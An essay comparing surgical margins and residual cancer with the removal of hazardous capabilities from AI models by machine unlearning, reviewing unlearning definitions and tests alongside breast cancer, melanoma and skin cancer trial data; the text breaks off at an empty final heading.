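# Surgical Margins and Residual Disease as a Model for Complete Machine Unlearning

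## Tumour removal and capability removal: the terms of the comparison

Surgeons normally remove some healthy-looking tissue along with a solid tumour, because tumours often extend beyond their apparent edge. *Evaluation of Resection Margins in Breast Conservation Therapy* (Emmadi and Wiley, 2012) describes breast masses as often irregular, with ill-defined strands running in different directions. Doctors call the rim of healthy-looking tissue the surgical margin, and they also use "margin" for the cut edge that a pathologist (a doctor who diagnoses disease from tissue) examines afterwards.

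Machine unlearning, a much younger practice than tumour surgery, means changing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or a certain capability, such as how to make a biological weapon. Developers seem to face a similar problem to surgeons, because they cannot see where the capability ends either. Surgeons deal with this uncertainty by removing more than the visible target. Whether developers should do the same depends on what "margin", "residue" and "complete" mean in each field.

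### From the operating table to the microscope

Much of the margin literature concerns breast cancer, where surgeons often try to save the breast. A lumpectomy removes the tumour with a rim of surrounding tissue, while a mastectomy removes the whole breast. After a lumpectomy, the surgeon marks the removed tissue, called the specimen, with sutures or clips to show the pathologist how it was oriented in the body. This matters because the surgeon may have to go back and remove more tissue from a particular side if tumour reaches it, according to Allison's (2026) *Protocol for the Examination of Resection Specimens from Patients with Invasive Carcinoma*, the reporting standard of the College of American Pathologists.

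The pathologist then paints the outside of the specimen with ink, often in a different colour for each side. Under the microscope, the ink distinguishes the specimen's true surface from edges cut later in the laboratory. *Resection Ratios and Tumor Eccentricity in Breast-Conserving Surgery Specimens* (2024) describes a hospital protocol in which staff ink the fresh specimen, freeze it, and slice it at intervals of about 3 mm, starting from the side nearest the nipple. They always prepare stained thin sections from the first and last slices, and from the slices in between mainly if those seem to contain tumour.

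What the pathologist can learn depends on the direction of the cut. A section perpendicular to the surface shows tumour and ink together, so the pathologist can measure the gap between them, but it covers only a narrow strip of the surface. A shave, a thin slice taken along the surface, covers more ground but shows only whether tumour is present. According to Emmadi and Wiley, pathologists prefer the perpendicular section because the width of the gap helps predict whether disease remains.

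A positive margin means tumour cells at the cut edge, or "at ink", but the exact criteria vary. Under the Dutch guideline behind the hospital protocol, invasive breast cancer must touch the ink over more than 4 mm before the margin counts as fully positive. For pancreatic cancer, *Predictive factors for long-term survival after surgery for pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* (2021) uses two competing definitions, one that requires tumour at the edge and one that also counts tumour within 1 mm of it. In breast pathology, cancer inside a lymph vessel at the edge does not make the margin positive, although Emmadi and Wiley warn that such a patient has a high risk of both residual and systemic disease.

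Pathologists also judge a margin clean from only a sample of it. Sunitsch, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *The misunderstanding of the R Classification*, note that the usual method examines less than 1% of the specimen's surface, and that deeper cuts into the same block of tissue may change the result from negative to positive. Second operations confirm that disease can lie beyond a clean margin. Emmadi and Wiley cite a study by Skripenova and Layfield that found residual invasive cancer in more than 25% of patients with margins under 2 mm and in 16% of those with margins over 2 mm.

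### What R0, R1 and R2 record

The R classification describes how much tumour remains in the patient, whereas the margin describes the removed specimen. R0 means no residual tumour, R1 means residual tumour visible only under a microscope, and R2 means residual tumour visible to the naked eye. Doctors write RX when they cannot tell. According to *The Evolving Concept of Complete Resection in Lung Cancer Surgery* (2021), the American Joint Committee on Cancer proposed the scheme in 1977. It covers the original tumour, the nearby lymph nodes and distant metastases (tumours that have spread elsewhere in the body). The categories correlate with survival; in a large lung cancer database, 73% of patients with an R0 resection were alive after five years, against 36% with R1 and 28% with R2, although the difference between R1 and R2 was not statistically significant.

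Many doctors take R0 to mean a clean margin. Sunitsch and colleagues tested this in an online survey of 202 German and Austrian physicians who deal with breast cancer. One question described a patient whose breast tumour had been removed with a wide, tumour-free margin, but who also had a confirmed liver metastasis that had not been operated on. The correct answer is R2, because visible tumour remains in the body. Only 18.1% of those who answered chose R2, while 70.8% chose R0. Among surgeons, 4.1% chose R2. Sunitsch and colleagues partly blame the official classification, which includes a comment that some users apply R only to the original tumour. But its supplement divides R2 into local residue (R2a), distant residue (R2b) and both together (R2c), which would make no sense if R described only the margin.

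### Residue near the wound and residue elsewhere

Residual disease means tumour cells that remain in the body after treatment, and their location determines whether a larger operation could have helped. After breast surgery, cells near the wound may be the tip of a strand that the surgeon cut through or a small separate focus in the surrounding tissue. Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, can grow along a duct system in patches separated by normal tissue, so a cut between patches looks clean even though more disease lies beyond it. A wider cut can remove this local residue if the surgeon guesses the right width.

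Other cells have already spread from the original tumour. The National Cancer Institute's dictionary of cancer terms uses *micrometastasis* for small numbers of such cells, too few for a screening or diagnostic test to pick up. Pathologists need a definition they can measure. In Allison's protocol, a deposit in a lymph node counts as a micrometastasis if it is larger than 0.2 mm, or has more than 200 cells in a single cross-section, and is no larger than 2 mm. Larger deposits are macrometastases, and smaller ones are recorded as isolated tumour cells. A node that contains only isolated tumour cells does not count as positive.

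The 200-cell threshold comes from geometry. A ball of tumour 0.2 mm across holds about 1,000 cells, and a pathologist who sees more than 200 in one slice can infer that the node probably holds more than 1,000. Allison calls the threshold a guideline and leaves borderline cases to judgement. *Tumor Staging of Endocervical Adenocarcinoma* (2021) applies the breast cancer limits of 0.2 mm and 2 mm to cervical cancer too, and reports that micrometastases there are associated with reduced survival, while isolated tumour cells generally are not.

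These measurements require a node that has been removed and sliced, and pathologists do not slice a patient's liver or skeleton to look for half-millimetre deposits. A breast cancer patient can therefore have a clean margin and an R0 classification while living tumour cells remain in the bone marrow, where a wider cut in the breast would not reach them. Surgeons can remove lymph nodes in a separate step, but for spread beyond the nodes they depend on treatment that travels through the whole body. According to Australian Cancer Trials, a public information site, doctors assume that such deposits exist in some cancers even when they cannot find them, so they give chemotherapy, hormonal drugs or biological drugs.

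### Weights, forget sets and the retrained reference

A language model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces from a given input. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly after each batch of text so that the model predicts its training text better. Each document normally shifts many weights a little, so its influence is spread across the model and mixed with that of other documents. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, and many unlearning methods use it to make the model worse at chosen material.

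The developer uses a forget set of data or questions to represent what the model should lose, and a retain set represents what it should keep. In the strict version of the problem, the forget set is a specific part of the training data and the retain set is the rest. The standard for complete removal is then the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without the forget set.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Unlearn*, state the standard in one line. Let D be the training data and F the forget set within it. Let A be the training procedure, so that A(D) is the original model, and let U be the unlearning procedure, which receives the data, the forget set and the original model. Unlearning is exact if and only if

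P( U(D, F, A(D)) ) = P( A(D ∖ F) )

where D ∖ F is the training data without the forget set, and P is the probability distribution over the models that a procedure can produce. The distribution is there because training involves chance. Two runs on identical data start from different random weights and meet the data in a different order, so they end in slightly different models, and it would be meaningless to require that unlearning hit one particular set of weights. The requirement is that nobody could tell, even statistically, whether a model came from unlearning or from retraining.

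Large models rarely meet this standard. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), who argue in *Position* for reserving the term "machine unlearning" for this strict problem, therefore also give an approximate version, in which the distance between the two distributions must stay below a chosen tolerance. The distance may concern the weights or only the model's behaviour. In both cases the comparison is with the retrained reference, so a perfectly unlearned model may still answer questions about the forget set if the same facts appear elsewhere in the training data or follow from other facts there. A model that refuses every such question scores better on a naive test of forgetting but is further from the retrained reference.

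### Deleting records and removing a capability

The formula is suited to removing a person's records from a model, but much less suited to removing a dangerous skill. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) separates the two problems with a toy example. A model has learned to recognise various shapes, and the forget set holds one star and two circles. A model retrained without those three items can no longer recognise the star, since few other stars remain in the data, but it still recognises the circles because many others remain. A developer who wanted to remove the whole category of circles would need a different reference model, trained without any circles, and would have to match it using the two circles in the forget set.

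This second task requires removal to generalise beyond the forget set, and methods built for the first task can fail badly at it. Triantafillou and colleagues point to work on corrupted training data, in which algorithms designed for a complete set of corrupted examples failed catastrophically when the developer had found only some of them.

Hazardous capabilities are a further difficulty because the broader reference still assumes that some definable portion of the data produced the capability. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that general capabilities may have no such portion. Their example is edge detection, which a model can learn from almost any images. Something similar may be true of parts of weapons expertise. A model could draw on microbiology textbooks, fermentation papers and laboratory equipment manuals, none of which is objectionable or would be named in a deletion request.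 Yoon and colleagues raise the same problem from a policy perspective. To make a model forget bomb-making, someone has to decide whether to remove only step-by-step instructions or also broadly relevant chemistry, and the training data does not determine the answer. They conclude that such work should have another name. Most researchers still call it unlearning, and that wider usage is more practical here because the dispute over margins is largely about capabilities.

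A model may stop showing knowledge because the knowledge has been removed from its weights, or because it has been suppressed, meaning that the weights still hold it but the model no longer shows it. A developer can suppress knowledge by training the model to reply that it does not know, or by lowering the probability of particular answers. Yoon and colleagues object that common tests cannot distinguish suppression from removal. One widely used benchmark, WMDP, scores a model on questions about biological, chemical and cyber hazards, and a low score is evidence only of suppressed performance. They also give the example of a company that trains a model on mathematical reasoning it had no permission to use, and then has to make the model unlearn it. The model may fail every problem in the forget set (the data to be unlearned) and still keep the general skill it gained from them, so the evaluator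 has to test it on new problems from outside that set.

A relearning test checks for traces of a capability that remain after suppression. The tester trains the unlearned model further on a little data and records how many training steps or tokens (word fragments) it needs to regain the target capability to a stated level. The tester should then give the retrained reference the same training, because a model that never had the capability can also learn it. Only relearning that is unusually fast compared with the reference suggests residue in the weights.

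### The correspondences

Yoon, Triantafillou and their colleagues write about models and make no comparison with surgery. The matches below are an analogy, and two of the six are doubtful.

| In surgery | In machine unlearning | How well the match holds |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | The target capability, which the forget set stands for | Fairly well, though a pathologist can recognise a tumour cell and a developer has to decide what belongs to the target |
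| Surgical margin | Adjacent knowledge removed along with the target | **Doubtful:** "near" has a plain meaning in a body and may have no equivalent in a model |
| Residual disease | Target knowledge that the weights still hold | Well as an idea; the split into local and distant residue depends on the row above |
| Recurrence | Return of the capability | **Doubtful:** harmless knowledge may rebuild a capability, while healthy tissue does not regrow the old tumour |
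| Lost function | Over-forgetting, the loss of knowledge that was meant to be kept | Well |
| Pathology report | Tests on the forget set and retain set, and relearning tests | Partly: the pathologist reads what came out, the evaluator can examine only what stayed in |

As the last row shows, unlearning is harder to check than surgery in one respect and easier in others. Unlearning yields no specimen, so there is no cut edge to ink. But an evaluator can copy the model and try to provoke a recurrence in the copy, which no surgeon can do with a patient. In principle, the evaluator can also compare the model with one retrained without the forget set, which is like having a version of the patient who never fell ill. In practice, retraining a frontier model is often too expensive, and Yoon and colleagues accept a stand-in, such as a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on the forget set,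 provided the developer says what it is.

A surgeon can measure in centimetres how near tissue is to a tumour. A developer has several possible measures of how near two texts are, and no obvious reason to expect them to agree. Two texts may be near because they share a subject, or because the model processes them in similar ways. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a third measure, cross-influence, which compares models trained with and without one example to see how much the chance of a correct answer on another example changes. This is perhaps the closest equivalent to anatomical distance, because it tracks how much one example depends on another. It also takes a lot of computation, and it need not follow subject matter. A chapter on industrial drying might help a model answer a weapons question more than a news report about weapons would. If so, a margin drawn by topic would remove the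 news report and leave the chapter.

A tumour recurs from tumour cells that the treatment missed. Healthy tissue can develop a new cancer, but it does not recreate the old one. A model that has lost a set of hazardous facts, however, may retain enough chemistry and biology to work them out again. The retrained reference has the same chemistry and biology. If it can derive the facts from the retained data, then by the strict definition a correctly unlearned model should be able to derive them too. A developer could therefore completely remove the forget set and still have a model with the dangerous capability.

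## What wider margins have done for cancer patients

Anyone applying surgical margins to machine unlearning needs to know how well they have worked in surgery. The longest record is for breast cancer, which surgeons treated for about half a century on the assumption that a larger operation was safer. Researchers then tested that assumption in randomised trials, which assigned patients to operations by chance.

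### Halsted's wide operation and Fisher's objection

In the 1890s William Halsted, a surgeon at Johns Hopkins Hospital, became known for the radical mastectomy. The operation removed all the breast tissue, the chest muscle and the lymph nodes under the arm, according to Arizona State University's article on his 1894 paper, *The Results of Operations for the Cure of Cancer of the Breast*. Halsted thought that breast cancer began locally and spread through neighbouring tissue and lymph vessels to the nodes, and only later to distant organs. Surgeons who followed him also regarded local recurrence as the cause of distant metastases, according to *Oncoplastic and reconstructive breast surgery*. On that view, a surgeon would cure the patient by cutting widely enough to leave no cancer that could spread again.

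Microscopic studies seemed to support Halsted's operation. *The Operative Treatment of Cancer of the Breast* (1898) reports a lecture by the surgeon Butlin, who had adopted the operation as his routine. Butlin relied on research by Heidenhain and Stiles, who had found cancer in the sheet of tissue covering the chest muscle even when, to the naked eye, there was a considerable gap between that sheet and the tumour.

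Halsted's results were also far better than those of his contemporaries. *ASBrS Keynote Address* (Mann, 2025) puts local recurrence at leading European centres in the late nineteenth century at 50–70%, compared with 9% in Halsted's 1907 series, where another 16% had regional recurrence. An admiring *Book Review* of the period counted 13 local and 22 regional recurrences in 133 operations. It also described the burden on patients, who underwent two to four hours of surgery, lost both chest muscles, and needed skin grafts from the thigh as large as a hand.

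In the same review, only 31 of the 76 women who had their operation more than three years earlier were alive without recurrence. Well over half of this group had therefore relapsed or died, while about a quarter of all the patients had a recurrence near the wound. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because many of the 133 operations were recent, and some women will have died of other causes. Still, the gap suggests that the cancer often came back in places where Halsted had not operated.

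Bernard Fisher, an American surgeon, later proposed an explanation. *Stereotactic Radiation for Oligometastatic and Oligoprogressive Stage IV Breast Cancer* describes his view, dominant in the field from about 1985 to 2015, that even an apparently early breast cancer has usually sent microscopic deposits around the body by the time it is diagnosed. If Fisher was right, a larger operation might reduce recurrence near the wound but would hardly change how many women died, whereas on Halsted's view more women should die after smaller operations.

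### Two trials of smaller operations

In 1971, the National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project (NSABP), a North American trial network, began its B-04 trial. It compared radical mastectomy with total mastectomy, which removes the breast but leaves the chest muscle and underarm nodes. *Twenty-five-year follow-up of a randomized trial comparing radical mastectomy, total mastectomy* (Fisher, Jeong and colleagues, 2002) reports on 1,079 women whose nodes seemed healthy on examination and 586 whose nodes seemed cancerous. The first group had a radical mastectomy, a total mastectomy with radiotherapy, or a total mastectomy alone. After a total mastectomy alone, surgeons removed the nodes only if they later became cancerous. The second group had either a radical mastectomy or a total mastectomy with radiotherapy.

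The larger operation did not measurably prolong life. Among women with apparently healthy nodes, the hazard ratio for death was 1.03 for total mastectomy alone compared with radical mastectomy (a ratio of 1 would mean identical death rates). The 95% confidence interval was 0.87 to 1.23, so the radical operation may still have a modest benefit, and Fisher and colleagues say they cannot exclude differences of a few percentage points. The hazard ratio for total mastectomy with radiotherapy was 1.08 in these women and 1.06 in those with cancerous nodes, and neither differed significantly from 1.

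*NSABP B-04 trial 25 years later* (Kim, Markushin and colleagues, 2019) explains that the trial was a good test of the operations because doctors in the early 1970s had no drug treatment to give after breast surgery that could have hidden a difference between them. After 25 years, 25% of the women with apparently healthy nodes were alive after radical mastectomy and 26% after total mastectomy alone, even though pathologists had found hidden cancer in the removed nodes of about 40% of the radical group. Overall survival is a crude measure over such a long period, because about 60% of the deaths among these women had causes other than breast cancer. But survival free of distant disease was also similar, at 46% after radical mastectomy and 43% after total mastectomy alone.

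The treatments did change how often cancer recurred near the wound. *Locoregional Management of Breast Cancer* reports that, among women with apparently healthy nodes, the ten-year local recurrence rate was 4.4% after radical mastectomy, 7.7% after total mastectomy alone and 1.1% after total mastectomy with radiotherapy. The best local control therefore came from a smaller operation followed by radiation.

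In B-06, which began in 1976 and enrolled women with tumours of up to 4 cm, the NSABP went further and left most of the breast in place. Surgeons performing a lumpectomy removed only enough tissue to obtain tumour-free margins, according to *De-Escalating the Management of In Situ and Invasive Breast Cancer*. *Twenty-year follow-up of a randomized trial comparing total mastectomy, lumpectomy* (2002) covers 1,851 women who had a total mastectomy, a lumpectomy alone or a lumpectomy with radiotherapy. Cancer recurred in the same breast in 39.2% of women after lumpectomy alone and in 14.3% after lumpectomy with radiotherapy. The risk of death did not differ significantly from that after mastectomy, with hazard ratios of 1.05 for lumpectomy alone and 0.97 for lumpectomy with radiotherapy.

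Nearly two in five women who had only a lumpectomy saw the cancer return in the breast, yet the investigators detected no excess of deaths among them. A woman whose cancer lies entirely inside the narrow cut needs no more surgery. If the cancer has already reached her liver or bones, no operation on the breast will remove it. A wider operation therefore saves a life only when cancer remains between the narrow cut and the wide one, and would kill the woman before a doctor found and treated it. B-04 and B-06 suggest that few women are in that position.

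These results can hold even if Fisher's theory is not true of every patient. In B-06, radiotherapy was associated with slightly fewer deaths from breast cancer, though the difference was marginally significant and partly offset by an increase in other deaths. Cancer left in the breast probably does kill some patients. The trials are evidence against the strong form of Halsted's theory, in which the extent of the operation largely determines who survives, but they do not show that leaving cancer in the breast is harmless.

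### The last few millimetres

B-06 compared lumpectomy with removal of the whole breast. Once lumpectomy became routine, surgeons disagreed about the narrower question of how much healthy tissue should separate the tumour from the inked edge of the specimen. *Optimizing Surgical Margins in Breast Conservation* (Ananthakrishnan, Balci and Crowe, 2012) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 breast cancer surgeons in which 15% accepted any margin without tumour at the ink, half accepted 2 mm, and 3% accepted 1 cm.

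The best-known early figures come from Gage, Schnitt and colleagues, who in 1996 sorted patients into four groups by what the pathologist saw at the edge of the removed tissue. *Preoperative Localization and Surgical Margins in Conservative Breast Surgery* (Corsi, Sorrentino and colleagues, 2013) gives the five-year results.

| Margin | What the pathologist saw | Local recurrence within five years |
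|---|---|---|
| Negative | More than 1 mm between tumour and ink | 3% |
| Close | 1 mm or less, but no tumour at the ink | 2% |
| Focally positive | Tumour at the ink in three or fewer low-power microscope fields | 9% |
| More extensively positive | Tumour at the ink over a larger area | 28% |

Recurrence rises steeply once tumour touches the ink, and more so when more tumour touches it. If none does, the width of the gap between tumour and ink makes no visible difference. Park and colleagues found a similar pattern in another series that Corsi and colleagues cite. After eight years, recurrence was 7% with negative or close margins, 14% with focally positive margins and 27% with extensively positive ones. But in a series of 1,021 tumours, Peterson found more recurrence with focally close margins (17%) than with focally positive ones (10%), which suggests that these rates depend heavily on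 other features of the patients and their treatment.

Houssami and colleagues twice pooled studies of surgical margins and local recurrence. *Novel techniques for intraoperative assessment of margin involvement* (Dumitru, Douek and Benson, 2018) summarises both analyses. The first, in 2010, covered 21 studies and 14,571 patients. The odds of local recurrence were 2.42 times as high with a positive margin, but recurrence did not differ significantly between margins of more than 1, 2 and 5 mm after adjusting for follow-up time and for extra radiotherapy and hormonal treatment. The second analysis covered 28,162 patients and 1,506 recurrences, and gave an odds ratio of 2.44 for positive margins. Requiring a wider margin again did not significantly reduce recurrence.

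Based on this evidence, two American societies, one of surgical oncologists and one of radiation oncologists, issued a consensus statement in 2014 that the margin around an invasive breast cancer is adequate if no ink touches the tumour. More than two-thirds of US surgeons adopted the rule within a few years. At Memorial Sloan-Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, the share of patients who needed a second excision fell from 21% to 15%.

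British surgeons read the same research differently. Few patients in the second analysis allowed a direct comparison between a margin of 1 mm and one that merely had no tumour at the ink. Finding no significant difference between them was therefore weak evidence that the first millimetre is useless, and the Association of Breast Surgery set its minimum at 1 mm. The second analysis also gives this caution some support, because close margins had an odds ratio of 1.74, as Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) note in *Recurrence Rate Following Breast Conservation Surgery*.

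Vicini and colleagues enlarged the dataset to 55,302 women in 38 studies. Fitzal (2018), in *Post SABCS local therapy and radiology*, reports that recurrence was significantly lower above each threshold Vicini's group tested, with hazard ratios of 0.43 to 0.53. But the crude five-year recurrence rates differed little, at 3.5%, 3.3% and 3.2% when the group defined a negative margin as 1, 2 or 5 mm. On those figures, raising the requirement from 1 mm to 5 mm would spare about three women in a thousand a recurrence within five years, and many more would need a second operation. Vicini called 2 mm the optimum but advised surgeons to operate again only when tumour touched the ink.

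Bundred and colleagues then reopened the debate over whether margins should be at least 1 mm. *Re-Excision After Positive Margins in Breast-Conserving Surgery* (D'Archi, Carnassale and colleagues, 2025) reports that Bundred's meta-analysis had enough data to compare "no ink on tumour" with 1 mm, and that Bundred's group asked for international guidelines to move to 1 mm. In their data, inadequate margins were associated with about twice the rate of both local and distant recurrence. The link with distant recurrence is more surprising, since Fisher's theory would predict little connection between the edge of the specimen and cancer in the liver.

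Two explanations fit this finding. Cancer left in the breast may have spread later, as Halsted would have expected. Or tumours that reach the edge of a specimen may tend to be larger and more aggressive, and so more likely to have spread before the operation. In the second case, a wider cut would improve the pathology report without helping the patient. Wang and colleagues similarly suspect bias in the data on close margins, and they describe the 1 mm recommendation as a pragmatic choice that the studies do not establish.

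Their own evidence does not settle the matter either. The Cambridge Breast Unit accepts a margin under 1 mm on one side if no tumour touches the ink and the other three margins are wider. Among 372 women followed for a median of 5.2 years, the policy spared 26 a further operation, which reduced reoperations by a third. Six cancers came back in the breast: four among 332 women with wide margins (about 1%), one among the 26 with close margins (about 4%) and one among 14 with tumour at the ink (about 7%). The difference is not statistically significant, but six recurrences are too few to make a significant result likely. The low total shows that the unit's patients did well overall, but it does not rule out that the first millimetre matters somewhat.

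### Why the width data are hard to trust

None of these studies assigned margin width at random. Surgeons decide how much tissue to remove based on the tumour, the breast and the patient's wishes, each of which may also affect recurrence. Such differences between patients can make comparisons of larger and smaller operations misleading. *Effectiveness Without Efficacy* cites cancer registries in which women who kept the breast lived longer than women who had a mastectomy, including one American study of 132,149 patients. B-06, which assigned the operation at random, found no survival benefit from keeping the breast. A more likely explanation for the registry results is that healthier women, or women with less dangerous tumours, more often had the smaller operation.

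The measurements are also poor, partly because pathologists sample so little of the surface. D'Archi and colleagues list several ways in which the distance itself can mislead. Soft breast tissue flattens after removal, and formalin shrinks it, so the tumour can appear nearer to the edge than it was in the body. Ink can also run into cracks and make tumour falsely appear to reach the surface. A difference of 1 mm may be smaller than these errors. In the studies Vicini pooled, a median of 41% of patients had a second excision, so Fitzal doubts that anyone could state the final width accurately in millimetres.

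A second operation gives a direct check on what the first one left behind. D'Archi and colleagues studied 135 women in Rome who had another operation because of a positive margin, and in 69 of them the pathologist found no remaining cancer. Some of these margins may have been false positives. In other cases, heat from the surgical instruments or inflammation after surgery may have killed the last cells, or the pathologist may have missed them. Pathologists found residual tumour more often when more sides were involved, in 26.5% of women with one involved side, 52.8% with two and 84% with three.

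Recurrence is an imperfect measure of what the surgeon left behind, because some tumours that doctors count as recurrences are new cancers (about half, according to an estimate that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues cite). A wider margin around the old tumour would probably not prevent these new cancers, so counting them could make any effect of width on true recurrence look smaller than it is.

### Melanoma, where chance decided the width

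Unlike in the breast studies, investigators have assigned margin width at random in trials of melanoma, a cancer of the skin's pigment cells. Surgeons can measure the margin on the skin with a ruler before they cut. The margins are much wider than in breast surgery, usually between 1 and 5 cm.

*Wide versus narrow excision margins for high-risk, primary cutaneous melanomas* (Hayes et al., 2016) reports on 900 patients, mostly in Britain, with melanomas thicker than 2 mm. Surgeons cut either 1 cm or 3 cm from the tumour. After a median of 8.8 years, 194 patients in the narrow group had died of melanoma, compared with 165 in the wide group (hazard ratio 1.24, confidence interval 1.01 to 1.53). This difference was only just statistically significant, and the difference in deaths from all causes was not significant.

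*2-cm versus 4-cm surgical excision margins for primary cutaneous melanoma thicker than 2 mm* (Utjés et al., 2019) reports a trial of 936 patients in Sweden, Denmark, Estonia and Norway. After a median of 19.6 years, 192 patients had died of melanoma in the 2 cm group and 205 in the 4 cm group. The hazard ratio was 0.95 (confidence interval 0.78 to 1.16).

For thick melanomas, a 1 cm margin may be too narrow, and widening the margin from 2 cm to 4 cm brought no detectable benefit in almost twenty years. The useful limit is probably near 2 cm, although neither trial compared 1 cm with 2 cm directly. Width can matter well beyond a clear edge, contrary to what the breast data might suggest, and in the British trial it may have affected deaths as well as local recurrence.

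### Treatment of what the surgeon leaves

Breast surgeons can accept very narrow margins partly because they do not rely on surgery alone. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues interpret a negative margin as a sign that any cancer left in the breast is probably small enough for radiotherapy to control.

Wider surgery is a poor substitute for radiotherapy. *Do All Patients Require Radiotherapy after Breast-Conserving Surgery?* lists a Scottish trial of 585 women whose surgeons took a margin of 1 cm, far more than the American consensus now requires. After a median of 5.7 years, the cancer had recurred locally in 24.5% of the women without radiotherapy and 5.8% of those who received it. In a Milan trial, surgeons removed a whole quadrant of the breast around tumours of up to 2.5 cm, and the ten-year recurrence rates were 23.5% without radiotherapy and 5.8% with it. Cancer evidently remained, or arose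 again, well beyond what most surgeons would consider a generous margin.

Drugs reduce recurrence in the breast as well as distant spread. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe two later NSABP trials, both of which counted a margin as negative if no ink touched the tumour. In B-14, women whose tumours responded to oestrogen received either tamoxifen, which blocks the hormone, or a placebo. Ten-year local recurrence after breast-conserving surgery was 4.3% with tamoxifen and 14.7% without. B-13 tested chemotherapy in women whose tumours did not respond to oestrogen, and recurrence was 2.6% with chemotherapy and 13.4% without. Nobody studying breast margin width has claimed a reduction that large from a few extra millimetres beyond a clear edge.

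How much a drug helps depends on the tumour. Among women whose tumours scored high on a 21-gene test of recurrence risk, Mamounas and colleagues found local or regional recurrence in 18.4% of those given no drugs, 15.8% of those given tamoxifen alone, and 7.8% of those given tamoxifen and chemotherapy. Triple-negative cancers, which lack the three receptors that doctors most often target with drugs, recur locally more often than other types, but retrospective studies do not find better local control after mastectomy than after lumpectomy with radiotherapy.

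Old margin data may also be less relevant to surgeons now that treatment has improved. B-06 recorded in-breast recurrence of about 14% over 20 years after lumpectomy and radiotherapy. In NSABP trials from the 1990s, the ten-year rates were between 3.5% and 6.5%, and *De-escalating breast and axillary surgery in breast cancer* puts recurrence in current practice below 2%. Better imaging and pathology account for some of the fall. But when so few cancers come back, a wider cut can prevent few recurrences, and a threshold derived from patients without modern drugs may be too cautious for patients who receive them.

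### Where the useful width ends

Ductal carcinoma in situ needs a wider margin than invasive breast cancer, probably because it grows in patches along the milk ducts. Corsi and colleagues cite a study of 291 women in which ten-year recurrence without radiotherapy was 28% with margins under 1 mm, 21% with margins of 1–9 mm and 19% with margins of 10 mm or more. They also cite a meta-analysis of 7,564 patients that found fewer recurrences with margins of at least 10 mm than with 2 mm. The American societies recommend 2 mm for this disease, while the British association recommends 1 mm, the same as for invasive cancer.

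In each of these cancers, most of the benefit comes from the first part of the margin. Clearing tumour from the edge of an invasive breast cancer is associated with a large fall in local recurrence, but any further gain beyond the first millimetre or two is small. For ductal carcinoma in situ the gain continues at wider margins, and for thick melanoma it may continue to about 2 cm. The useful distance depends on how far that kind of tumour tends to spread undetected through nearby tissue, and on how well radiotherapy and drugs treat what remains. Surgical experience therefore supports removing some healthy tissue around a target whose edge is uncertain, but not the general rule that removing more is safer. A threshold that holds for one cancer can be wrong by a factor of ten or more for another.

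## How surgeons look for disease left behind

Because pathologists examine only a sample of the edge, a patient with a clean report may still relapse. *Evaluating the relevance of surgical margins. Part one* (2023), a review for veterinary surgeons, notes that some tumours recur after a clean report, while others do not recur even though tumour cells lay at the edge. Doctors have tried to find more of the missed disease by examining the edge more thoroughly and by looking for tumour cells elsewhere in the body.

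### How much of the edge the pathologist sees

Each microscope section is only a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, so sections taken 3 mm apart show roughly a thousandth of the edge.

Tumour at the edge often covers a broad area, which makes it easier to find. When slices are 3 mm apart, a patch more than 3 mm wide has to cross at least one of them. A strand 0.5 mm wide, placed at random, has about a one in six chance of crossing one. Routine slicing therefore misses many thin strands but fairly reliably finds broad involvement, which carries a higher risk of recurrence.

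Some surgeons have the edge checked during the operation so that they can remove more tissue right away if needed. In a frozen section, the pathologist freezes a piece of the specimen and examines it within minutes. In touch cytology, the pathologist presses the cut surface against a glass slide and examines the cells that stick. Dumitru and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which frozen section in breast surgery had a sensitivity (the share of positive cases detected) of 86% and a specificity (the share of negative cases correctly called negative) of 96%. Cytology had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 95%.

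Those figures look high, but such studies normally judge a quick test against the later laboratory report. The test can match that report perfectly and still miss thin strands that the report also missed.

### Mohs surgery and the complete edge

Mohs surgery, which surgeons use mainly for skin cancer, avoids most of the sampling problem. The surgeon cuts at 45 degrees instead of straight down, so the specimen is shaped like a bowl. A technician presses the bowl flat, freezes it and cuts sections parallel to its outer surface, which puts the whole edge on the slides. If the surgeon sees tumour, they cut again and repeat the check until the edge is clear.

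Mosterd, Krekels and colleagues (2008), in *Surgical excision versus Mohs’ micrographic surgery for primary and recurrent basal-cell carcinoma*, compared Mohs surgery with standard excision in a randomised trial of the most common skin cancer. The trial covered 408 new tumours and 204 recurrent ones, all on the face. Surgeons in both groups began by removing the tumour with 3 mm of healthy-looking skin around it, so the main difference was how they checked the edge and what they did next. After standard excision, the pathologist found that the first cut was incomplete in 18% of the new tumours and 30% of the recurrent ones, and most of these patients had a second excision.

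*Current and Future Perspectives in Mohs Micrographic Surgery for Non-Melanoma Skin Cancers* also describes the ten-year results.

| Tumours | Recurrence at 5 years, standard excision | Recurrence at 5 years, Mohs | Recurrence at 10 years, standard excision | Recurrence at 10 years, Mohs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 4.1% | 2.5% | 12.2% | 4.4% |
| Recurrent | 12.1% | 2.4% | 13.5% | 3.9% |

The difference was statistically significant at both dates for recurrent tumours, but at neither date for new ones. After ten years, only 21 of the new tumours and 14 of the recurrent ones had come back. Mosterd and colleagues had lost about a third of the new tumours to follow-up by year five, mostly because elderly patients had died of other causes. The doctors who looked for recurrences also knew which operation each patient had had. Still, the advantage for recurrent tumours is large, and it makes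 sense that a full check helps most when the first cut so often misses part of the tumour.

Mosterd and colleagues estimated that the full check costs about €23,500 extra for each recurrence avoided among new tumours, but only about €3,200 among recurrent ones. Based on the five-year results, they considered standard excision probably sufficient for most new tumours. The ten-year gap of almost eight percentage points weakens the case for that advice, although the gap could still be due to chance.

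Mohs surgery is also an alternative to a wide margin, because the surgeon starts with a narrow cut and takes more only on the side where tumour appears. Better examination partly replaces the extra width, but about 4% of tumours still came back within ten years of an operation that ended with a clear edge. Tumour can be missed when the technician has to trim an uneven surface to obtain a complete section, and a tumour that grows in separate patches can continue beyond a truly clean edge.

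### Mutations in tissue that looks normal

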